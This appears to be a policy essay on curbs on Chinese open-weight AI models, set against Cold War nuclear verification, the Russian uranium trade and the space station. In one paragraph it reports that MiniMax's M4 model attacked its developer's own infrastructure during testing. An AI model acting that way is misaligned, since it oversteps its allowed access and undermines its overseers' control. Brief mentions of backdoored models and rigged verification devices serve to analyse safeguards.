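The supply of new Chinese weights is becoming less certain. In July 2026, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). That same month, Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against overinterpreting Xi's encouragement, because he also called for security and control in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with control.

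On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would not restrict hosted access, and it would automatically grant licences for open-source releases. An account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

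Because licensing would be automatic, the draft would change little for now. But it would give Beijing a procedure it could later use to refuse a licence for a particular model. Exempting hosted access also favours a type of dependence that gives suppliers more control.

DeepSeek set its own limits in December. Its policy compares each new model with existing ones in four areas, namely cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers:

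| Model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval |
| At or above the frontier | Documented proof of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's limits for unacceptable risk |

DeepSeek must test every candidate without the filters that protect its hosted service, which is sensible because downloaders won't have them. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that an internal ethics committee of at least seven members approves releases in the upper two tiers. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The tiers also depend on competitors' models, so if another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next release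 may drop to the lowest tier without being any safer.

MiniMax has gone further with M4, removing some capabilities from the public release and planning to provide them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax says M4 broke published encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing, so it had a good safety reason for the restriction. But foreign testers can't study the withheld capabilities, which puts them in much the same position as AISI when Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

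Open releases continue. Alibaba published a mid-sized Qwen4 model in early December, though in 2025 it was already selling its largest models only as a hosted service. American chip rules may also slow the next Chinese models.

### American proposals to discourage their use

The US government has considered several measures short of a ban. In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring American companies to disclose any use of Chinese models on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews, says officials wanted to discourage reliance without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to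 give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The Commerce Department had also examined adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says this would effectively block American access to their technology. That seems wrong, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to listed companies. Z.ai is already on the list, and its GLM-5.2 model was still free to download. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any lab for distilling American models.

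Disclosure would cost less than a ban and could help a regulator find the products affected by a newly discovered flaw. It would work for a company like Airbnb, which knows that it uses Qwen, but less well for a business whose software supplier adapted and renamed one of Qwen's 100,000 derivatives, since the business and the supplier may both be unaware that the model came from Qwen.

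## Nuclear inspection equipment that rivals had to trust

People who download a Chinese model can't be sure that nobody has planted a backdoor in it. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar worry about the instruments they used to inspect each other's nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the US told the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory, and the rules they then wrote let the host examine the inspectors' equipment. Later projects developed devices to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing anything else about the contents. The technical work went well, but governments made little regular use of it, mostly for political reasons.

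### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American weapons in Europe were an early concern because a thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting alone might have tried to use one. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* of 6 June 1962 committed the US to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Allied crews would then depend on Washington for the code.

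At about the same time, the US shared the idea for the locks with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues write that the US gave it "basic designs", while Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied the episode, says it shared only concepts. Ding's version seems more likely, because Soviet engineers could design their own lock once they knew the principle, and detailed drawings might have helped them defeat the American ones.

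The US had a selfish reason to help the Soviet Union lock its missiles. A missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer could have destroyed an American city, and a lock made that less likely without making the missile more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The main argument against sharing is that a government that trusts its locks may feel safe spreading its weapons among more units, which creates new dangers. But the Soviet Union already had many weapons and would have had to protect them somehow.

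Sharing the idea of weapon locks also created no dependence. The Soviet Union would hardly have installed American-built locks, since a hidden second code could have disabled its weapons. Inspection is harder to arrange without dependence, because one side's instrument usually has to go inside the other's territory.

### Measuring each other's explosions

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries did not ratify it until 1990, although both said they were obeying it. American critics argued that nobody could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

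The US relied on seismometers outside the Soviet Union to measure Soviet nuclear tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that officials described the readings as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that a 150-kiloton test would give a reading between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 percent of the time. Rock under Nevada also weakens seismic waves more than rock under the Soviet test sites, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated the size of explosions elsewhere. It put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The US government did not correct enough for this effect, and for most of the 1980s it accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

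Ronald Reagan's administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that works at the test site:

1. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it.
2. The bomb explodes, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock.
3. A recorder on the surface measures how quickly the cable gets shorter, over a few thousandths of a second.
4. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

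The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. But for a test near the treaty limit, an error of one metre in the cable's distance from the explosion changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

At a summit in December 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to try their monitoring methods on each other's nuclear tests, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring.

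The Joint Verification Experiment also gave the Americans their first Soviet yield figures and rock samples. The Soviet Union shared the yields of five earlier tests, which would help anyone interpret seismic readings from the same sites. Van der Vink and Paine report that the United States refused to publish these figures even though the Soviet Union had agreed to it.

CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. American officials insisted that the test had complied. They were probably right, since CORRTEX's stated error of 30 percent meant that a 140-kiloton explosion could give a reading as high as 182. But the result was awkward for the US, which had accused the Soviet Union of violations based on similarly uncertain readings.

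Each government had a second way to check the results, so neither depended completely on the other's instrument. The two countries then negotiated a protocol on verification, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. For tests above 50 kilotons, the protocol let the other country measure the yield at the site or use seismic stations inside the host's territory. For tests above 35 kilotons, inspectors could examine the hole and the surrounding rock.

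The US never got to use these rights on a Soviet test. They applied only to tests at least 200 days after the treaty entered into force, or from the end of June 1991, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990. The US kept testing until 1992, so only Moscow had tests to inspect.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the CORRTEX debate mainly delayed a complete ban on nuclear testing. CORRTEX can't detect a secret test, because it needs a hole beside the bomb and inspectors must already know where and when the test will happen. A 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismometers. Combining three independent seismic measurements, for example, would reduce an uncertainty factor of 2 to about 1.5. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental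 group that ran its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so neither was neutral. But a former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues valued CORRTEX's limitations because arguing about it would help them put off a full ban.

Their criticism of the choice of instrument is convincing, but it doesn't make the experiment a failure. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits it with making ratification possible. The paper also quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada and thought the experiment's main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists. The experiment also led to unusually detailed rules for equipment that two enemies had to trust.

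### What the host and the inspector each fear

In this kind of inspection, the host fears that the inspector's device will collect more information than the two sides agreed. For example, a cable ten metres from an exploding bomb might carry electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design. The inspector fears that the host will tamper with the device so that a large explosion looks small. If the host builds the device instead, the inspector has to trust a machine made by the country under inspection.

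The protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) dealt with both fears by giving each side some control at every stage:

- The host could examine a complete set of the equipment in advance, along with its circuit diagrams, and had 45 days to object to any component.
- The inspectors could then deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose one for them to use and could examine the other for up to 30 days without the inspectors present.
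- The host mixed the measuring cables from both sets while the inspectors watched, and divided them at random into two new sets before choosing one.
- Both sides put their own seals on the chosen cables and could check them before anyone opened the containers.
- The host supplied a device that cut off any signal unrelated to the yield, from a list that both sides had approved. Either side could test the device, but could touch it only while the other watched.

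If the inspectors hid a transmitter in one of the two sets, there would be a one-in-two chance that the host would pick the other set for use and examine the bugged one. If they hid transmitters in both, the host would certainly examine a bugged set. These odds would deter most governments, provided that the examination was good enough to find a bug.

The host still had an advantage. If the inspectors' equipment broke down and the host had not caused the fault, the host could go ahead with the test. The inspectors would then lose their best measurement, although they could still use their seismometers at home.

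### A device that shows only yes or no

Checking a warhead is harder than measuring an explosion because the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals information about how it is made. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists hold a radiation detector close to a warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea. The detector found signs of both plutonium and uranium. A state might allow this once for a demonstration but would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors take such readings from every type of weapon it owns.

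An information barrier is a system that processes the detector's readings inside a closed box and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designed one for plutonium. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes its three tests:

1. Is there plutonium in the container?
2. Is it weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
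3. Does it weigh more than an agreed minimum?

For the first two questions, the system measured the energies of gamma rays, which differ between isotopes. For the third, it also counted neutrons. Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kg. A container with 4 kg of plutonium and an isotope ratio of 15 to 1 passes, and so does one with 6 kg and a ratio of 20 to 1. The inspector sees the same result for both, so he or she doesn't learn how much plutonium the host puts in a weapon.

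A pass doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, because any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass. The barrier also makes cheating harder to notice. An inspector who could see the full readings might spot something odd, but a green light looks the same whether or not the device has been tampered with. The inspector can test the device on a sample of known material, but the host might rig it to work properly until someone gives a hidden signal. Designers of checks on AI chips face a similar problem.

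### Choosing devices at random

The inspector can open other devices that are supposed to be identical to the one used for the measurement. The host can't let the inspector take home and open the used device itself, because its memory might still hold readings from a secret object.

Suppose the host supplies ten devices. The inspector picks three at random to dismantle and then picks one of the remaining seven to use. If the host has rigged five of the ten, the chance that all three dismantled devices are clean is:

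5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12

The host would therefore be caught 11 times out of 12. It might do better to rig only one device, which escapes dismantling 70 percent of the time. But the inspector then uses that device only one time in seven, so the cheat succeeds 10 percent of the time (7/10 × 1/7). The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Devices rigged, out of ten | Chance that the host is caught | Chance that the cheat succeeds |
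|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 83% | 10% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |

In the remaining cases, the inspector happens to use a clean device and nobody learns of the attempt. The host's best choice is to rig two devices, and even then the host is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed.

Dismantling more of the ten devices raises the chance of catching a cheating host, but if only one device is rigged, the inspector still has a one in ten chance of using it. The host would have to supply more devices to lower that chance. With a hundred, it would be 1 percent.

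All these odds hold only if the inspector can recognise a rigged device after opening it, and the host can't predict the inspector's choice or swap the devices afterwards. The first condition is more realistic for simple electronics than for a modern processor. Simple devices are also cheaper to build in large numbers and destroy.

The test-ban protocol used the same principle but reversed the roles, so the inspector supplied the equipment and the host chose which set to examine. It also shows that the method doesn't require many copies if being caught would harm the cheat enough.

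### Why the Trilateral Initiative stopped

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, aimed to let the IAEA monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium that Russia and the US had removed from their weapons programmes, so that neither could put it back. The US had placed 12 tonnes of such material under IAEA safeguards in 1993, but could withdraw it at any time. The inspectors could not be allowed to learn any design secrets, because the IAEA employs inspectors from many countries and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others obtain weapons.

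The participants considered four levels of checking. The least demanding covered only unclassified material, and the most demanding would have followed warheads from when they came off their missiles. The participants chose the second level, at which inspectors could check classified objects for plutonium or uranium but would not try to confirm that they were warheads. This was a sensible compromise for a system meant to keep material out of weapons, but it could not have shown how many warheads either country had dismantled.

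They also needed to decide how many containers to check. They assumed that diverting about 1 percent of the monitored stock could matter strategically. If the host had secretly emptied ten of a store's 1,000 containers, inspectors who measured about 260 at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. Measuring that many would be laborious but feasible, and inspectors could then use seals to avoid measuring every container again.

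In its final report in 2002, the project's working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The group was most confident about plutonium and described other materials only as promising. The participants had largely agreed on arrangements for the first two sites, a Russian store at Mayak and an American one at Savannah River, in South Carolina. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative and had reason to present it favourably, acknowledges that significant practical issues remained.

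Politics ended the initiative before the IAEA could inspect anything. In 2000 the US and Russia made a separate agreement to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each, which drew attention away from the trilateral work. Different American officials negotiated it, and the IAEA first heard of it when the talks were nearly over. The governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested in the initiative than their predecessors. In a later conference summary, Shea wrote that they decided to "call it a success, and walk away". By the autumn of 2002 the US and Russia had agreed that each could sign its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither had to.

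The three parties were close to agreeing on a model text in November 2001. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the text could still be the basis for new agreements. Using it would shorten negotiations, but the equipment would probably need a new security review, since electronics from the 1990s may have weaknesses that were unknown at the time.

### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway are allies, but their project faced a similar legal obstacle, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain is not allowed to help it acquire any. Hoibraten (2011) describes the project as the first in which a nuclear state and a non-nuclear state worked together on verifying warhead dismantlement. The two countries started with what they considered the easiest task, following a single warhead through dismantlement.

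Work began in 2007. Mykkeltveit (2012) says the two countries set out to build an information barrier that was "robust, simple and relatively inexpensive", qualities that would suit a system in which inspectors destroy some of the devices. They developed it together, so each could examine the design from the start. They also worked on managed access, the rules for letting inspectors into a secret site while covering or removing anything they aren't allowed to see.

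The UK government describes two exercises in which Norway played a country with an imaginary warhead and Britain played the inspector. In December 2008 the teams visited the facilities and negotiated what the inspectors would be allowed to do, and in June 2009 they carried out the inspection. Because Britain wasn't the host, no real British secrets were at risk. This made the exercises possible but also easier than a real inspection, in which the host would have much more to lose from a mistake.

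The project lasted for years and produced useful methods, but it was never meant to start regular inspections. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) described its aim as developing tools for "possible future use". *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still presented the project as research.

No treaty required Britain or any other nuclear state to dismantle warheads in front of foreign inspectors. The major American-Russian arms treaties limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but left each country to dismantle its retired warheads in private. The 1988 experiment had led to binding rules because the treaty they applied to had already been signed. Britain and Norway had no such treaty, and better equipment alone was unlikely to persuade governments to negotiate one.

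## Russian uranium and the space station: cooperation that created dependence

American monitors spent years inside Russian plants while Russia turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations. The two countries also built the International Space Station together, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile states. Both projects left the United States dependent on Russia, which still supplied 26 percent of its uranium enrichment in 2025. From 2011 to 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only in Russian spacecraft. Russia raised prices and made threats, but it never fully cut off uranium or flights to the station.

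### From warheads to reactor fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left thousands of surplus warheads and a nuclear industry that struggled to pay its staff, so theft was a serious danger. That year Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested diluting the warheads' uranium and selling it as reactor fuel, according to Good Energy Collective's *Megatons to Megawatts*. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013.

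The fuel supplied about 10 percent of American electricity for 20 years, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion. Officials said the uranium was equivalent to 20,000 warheads. That figure comes from dividing the 500,000 kg by 25 kg per warhead, since nobody counted the weapons.

Russian plants diluted the uranium as a gas, by joining a pipe of weapons-grade material to a pipe of very weakly enriched material. With typical figures, 1 kg at 90 percent and 29.5 kg at 1.5 percent make 30.5 kg of reactor fuel:

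(1 × 90% + 29.5 × 1.5%) ÷ 30.5 = 4.4%

From 1999 the United States installed instruments that continuously measured flow and enrichment in the two incoming pipes and the outgoing one. If an operator had fed in weaker uranium and called it weapons-grade, the three readings would not have matched the formula. American monitors also visited the plants where Russia converted weapons metal into gas. They measured the enrichment of material in closed containers and applied seals that would show tampering. Russian monitors could visit American plants to check that the fuel stayed in civilian use.

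The Americans did not watch Russia dismantle the warheads, so they could not prove that every kilogram came from a weapon. This weakness matters less because uranium enriched to 4.4 percent can't fuel a bomb, whatever its origin, and most of this uranium has since been used in reactors.

### What happened to American enrichment

Enrichment companies charge by the separative work unit (SWU), a measure of effort. EIA's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, gives the formula. Making 1 kg of fuel at 4.4 percent from natural uranium takes about 6 SWU if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The 500 tonnes of weapons uranium became about 15,000 tonnes of fuel, so the agreement delivered the equivalent of:

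15 million kg × 6 SWU per kg = 90 million SWU

That is 4.5 million SWU a year for 20 years, more than a third of what American reactor operators bought in 2025. No American company could sell them that enrichment work.

The United States Enrichment Corporation, which the government privatised in 1998, was the main American enricher and the buyer of the Russian material. Its plants were old and used huge amounts of electricity, so reselling Russian enrichment was often more profitable than doing its own. It closed its last plant in 2013, filed for bankruptcy the next year and emerged as Centrus. The Russian fuel was only one cause of its decline. European competitors had centrifuges that needed far less power, and demand for fuel fell after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

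American dependence grew after the disarmament programme ended. Russia's share of American enrichment purchases rose from 17 percent in 2015 to almost 26 percent in 2025, according to nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026), which reposts a Bloomberg article. Sobalvarro (2025) finds that the United States relies on Russia mainly for enrichment, and much less for mining or converting uranium into gas. But enrichment is the step with the fewest alternative suppliers. Russia has about 44 percent of the world's capacity, according to The Deep Dive's *US Nuclear Fuel Supplier Warns of Enriched Uranium Shortage*, and USGS's *Uranium* names only two other large international suppliers, Urenco and the French company Orano.

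### Two bans with exemptions

In May 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium. The ban took effect on 11 August 2024 and runs until the end of 2040. Until the start of 2028, however, the energy secretary can waive the ban if a reactor has no other viable source of fuel or if the import is in the national interest (World Nuclear News, *DOE unveils process for Russian LEU import waivers*; U.S. Department of Energy, *Russian Uranium Ban Waiver Guidance*).

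Tenex, the Russian state supplier, wrote to its American customers within about a day of the signing. It gave them 60 days to get a waiver, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Uranium Supplier Tenex Issues Force Majeure Notice After US Ban*. S&P Global reported that without a waiver, Tenex would stop deliveries or want guarantees that customers would pay for fuel they might not be allowed to import. This put pressure on customers, though any supplier might have asked for the same. Centrus received a waiver in July for deliveries in 2024 and 2025. The energy department postponed its decision on later deliveries (S&P Global (2024)) and approved those for 2026 and 2027 only in August 2025 (TipRanks' *Centrus Energy Secures DOE Waiver Extension for LEU*).

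On 15 November 2024 Russia replied with its own restrictions on enriched uranium exports to the United States. These also had an exemption, for shipments that Russia's export-control agency licensed, and Tenex began applying for licences one shipment at a time. Both governments therefore allowed much of the trade they had banned. American operators bought about 3.28 million SWU from Russia in 2025, and on 18 November 2026 the head of Rosatom, Tenex's parent company, said deliveries were continuing (RT's *Лихачёв* (2026)).

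Prices have changed only modestly. Operators paid an average of $106.97 per SWU in 2023, $97.66 in 2024 and $108.70 in 2025, according to official data reported by S&P Global. Many of those purchases were made under contracts signed years earlier, so the averages probably understate what a new customer would pay.

At the 2025 average price, Russia's sales were worth about $357 million (3.28 million × $108.70). They covered roughly a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors, which generate a fifth of the country's electricity, so about 5 percent of that electricity depended on Russia. A long cut-off could therefore hurt the United States far more than it hurt Russia. A short one would do little harm, because reactors usually refuel every 18 to 24 months and operators hold stocks. At the end of 2025, operators owned 118 million pounds of uranium, nearly three times what they had loaded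 that year, though some of it still needed enriching.

The waiver deadline also changes Russia's incentives. When the ban took effect, Russia could expect more than three years of further sales, but by December 2026 it had about one year left. It now has less to lose by stopping early, so, by Copeland's argument about expectations, its restraint should weaken.

Replacement has been slow. The energy department chose six companies in December 2024 to compete for enrichment contracts, and in January 2026 it picked three, including Centrus, to receive $2.7 billion (Camacho 2026, *DOE gives 3 companies billions for nuclear fuel enrichment*). That left two years to add capacity before the waivers end. Centrus's chief executive warns of a "supply gap". He has a financial interest in saying so, but two years is very little time to build and license enrichment plants.

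### Who keeps the space station running

The United States invited Russia into its space station project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers employed so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran. How well this succeeded is hard to judge. In 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia because Russian organisations were still helping Iran's missile programme, and NASA later needed a legal waiver to buy seats on Russian spacecraft.

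The first part of the station reached orbit in 1998. According to NASA, Russia supplies the propulsion. Thin air slows the station, so engines must regularly push it higher. They also move it away from debris. American electric gyroscopes normally keep the station pointing the right way, but when they can't absorb any more turning force, Russian thrusters have to take over. The American side sends solar power to the Russian side and provides satellite communications.

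The partners can't simply separate. Universe Today's *Wondering how Dependant ISS is on Russia?* quotes NASA's explanation that the station "was not designed to be disassembled" and that the two halves share software as well as cables and pipes. The station has become slightly less dependent on Russia for propulsion. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised its orbit in 2022, and a SpaceX Dragon with extra engines did so in 2025, but neither has replaced everything the Russian engines do.

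### The Soyuz years

NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, and for almost nine years every astronaut travelling to the space station flew on Russia's three-seat Soyuz. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2019) reports that NASA bought 70 Soyuz seats for flights from 2006 to 2020, for $3.9 billion in total. The price of a round-trip seat rose from $21.3 million to $86 million.

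At the lowest price, 70 Soyuz seats would have cost about $1.5 billion, $2.4 billion less than NASA paid. Not all of the difference came from Russia's monopoly, because general prices and production costs also rose. But the seat price kept climbing even though the rouble lost about half its value against the dollar in 2014 and 2015, which should have made a Soyuz cheaper in dollars. The extra $2.4 billion, spread over 14 years, is still less than NASA spends on the station in one year.

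The United States was partly responsible for its long wait for a replacement for Soyuz. NASA had hoped to have American craft by 2015, but from 2011 to 2013 Congress gave the programme to develop them less money than NASA requested, and Boeing and SpaceX then ran into technical problems. Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion* cites an audit that put the cost of missing the 2015 date at close to $1 billion in Soyuz seats.

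NASA could not quickly buy more Soyuz seats if it ran short, because a Soyuz takes three years to build. In 2019 station officials warned that no Soyuz seats would be available for American or partner astronauts if the new American spacecraft were not flying by October 2020. SpaceX carried its first crew in May 2020, nine years after the last Shuttle flight and only months before that deadline. NASA still bought one more Soyuz seat that year, for about $90 million.

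### Why Russia did not carry out its threats

Russia had the most leverage in 2014, when NASA could send crews to the station only on Russian spacecraft. After the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said Russia would reject an American request to keep using the station beyond 2020 (The Christian Science Monitor's *Could Russia scuttle the International Space Station?*). He also said Russia would stop selling rocket engines to the United States unless it promised not to use them for military launches. Some newspapers reported that Russia was expelling NASA, but Dreier (2014), in *No, Russia Did Not Just Kick the U.S. Out*, pointed out that Rogozin had only threatened not to extend the partnership beyond 2020, which was still six years away.

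Russia needed the money. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quoted James Oberg, a former NASA official, as saying that the Kremlin pressed its space programme to earn 20 percent or more of its operating budget abroad. NASA was then paying about $70 million a seat. In 2015 Russia agreed to keep operating the station until 2024, and it kept delivering the engines for years.

The threats after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine were more alarming. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on America or Europe if the United States blocked cooperation. The former astronaut Scott Kelly told NPR that Russia had shown it was "capable of anything" (KACU (2022)). Yet in March a Soyuz brought the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei home on schedule. In July NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry some of each other's crew without payment. Rogozin's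 successor then announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

By 2022 Russia had lost the income from selling seats, so money no longer explains its restraint. It had no other station for its cosmonauts to visit and could not detach its half and operate it alone. An uncontrolled fall could also have hit Russian territory, since the station's orbit crosses the south of the country. Russia's threats still cost it the income from seats. The Insider's *The end of an era* describes how NASA set out after 2014 to phase out Russian technology, which eventually ended the sales.

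### A broken launch pad and an old station

On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz carrying two Russians and an American took off safely from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, but its exhaust wrecked part of the launch pad. Workers had not properly secured a movable service cabin, and the exhaust knocked it into the trench below, according to NASASpaceflight's *Baikonur Launch Pad restored, clearing path for Progress MS-33 ISS Mission* (2026). Russia had no other working pad for crews, so for the first time since 1961 it could not launch anyone into space (The Kyiv Independent's *Russia launches rocket from Baikonur Cosmodrome again*).

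Russia now needed American transport. A cosmonaut flew on a SpaceX Dragon in February 2026 under the seat swap, and American and Japanese ships could carry cargo. The swap also helped NASA that winter. In January, a medical problem forced a four-person Dragon crew to return early, and for about a month the only American on board was the one who had arrived by Soyuz. *Russia Completes Repairs to Site 31, Next Cargo Launch on March 22* (2026) reports that more than 150 Roscosmos employees, along with contractors, repaired the pad by early March.

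The partners' main problem is now the station's age. Air has leaked from a tunnel on the Russian side since 2019. *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) found that NASA and Roscosmos could not agree on what leak rate would be intolerable. In early June 2026, five of the seven crew members sheltered in a Dragon spacecraft while the other two prepared a major repair. Russia then cancelled it and opted for more sealant (*ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next*). In dealing with the leak, the Americans depend on Russian judgement as well as Russian equipment, although they can close a hatch between the two sides.

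The two countries have nevertheless extended their partnership. In July Russia agreed to operate the station through 2030, two years longer than it had promised (The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026)). In October Roscosmos said the seat swaps would also run until 2030, at America's request, and a Russian deputy prime minister said the countries were discussing keeping the station until 2032 (Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*). NASA has reason to want the swaps because Boeing's Starliner is still not certified to carry crews, so NASA would need the Soyuz again if SpaceX had to ground Dragon.

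### Whether the safety gain outlasted the leverage

Russia and the United States depend on each other to run the space station, and each would soon miss what the other provides. Russia could threaten to leave, but leaving would end its own programme. The uranium trade is more lopsided. If it stopped, Russia would lose a few hundred million dollars a year and could look for other buyers, while American reactor operators would need several years to replace the supply. Fuel stocks and the slow pace of refuelling have protected these operators more than Russia's need for their business has.

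The safety gain from the uranium agreement is secure, because the diluted uranium will not go back into warheads even if relations worsen. Russia kept a large stock of weapons uranium and can enrich more, so the agreement reduced the danger without ending it. But it is too early to say that the gain has outlasted Russia's leverage as a supplier, because Russia's share of the American market is larger than it was a decade ago and the waivers have another year to run.

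The United States could have had the disarmament without today's dependence. Cheap Russian fuel discouraged investment in American plants, but the United States had 20 years' notice that the agreement would end in 2013, and it waited more than a decade after that to pay for replacements.

The claim is weaker for the station. Russia's leverage from crew transport ended in 2020, and nobody can measure how many engineers the project kept away from foreign missile programmes. Its leverage from propulsion will last until the station comes down. NASA plans to use a SpaceX vehicle to steer the wreckage into the Pacific, but it also needs Russian cargo ships to hold the station steady beforehand. SpaceX received the contract in June 2024 with about five and a half years to deliver, whereas comparable NASA projects have taken eight and a half on average. If the vehicle is late, the United States will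 need Russia to keep the station in orbit until the vehicle is ready.

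## US-China talks on AI and the problem of checking each other's systems

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By the end of November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident, and neither appears to have announced that the talks due that month took place. The two countries have no agreement on AI comparable to the signed treaty that American and Soviet scientists worked from when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. Researchers have worked out in some detail how one country could check the other's AI computing without trusting its chips, but most of the equipment has yet to be built.

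### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry, and the meeting ended without an agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement, though the only evidence it gives is that the talks came first. If it is right, the talks achieved more than they appeared to.

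Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. Their description is broader than the White House's account, which mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. For example, a military could let AI interpret its early-warning radar and still leave that decision to a president.

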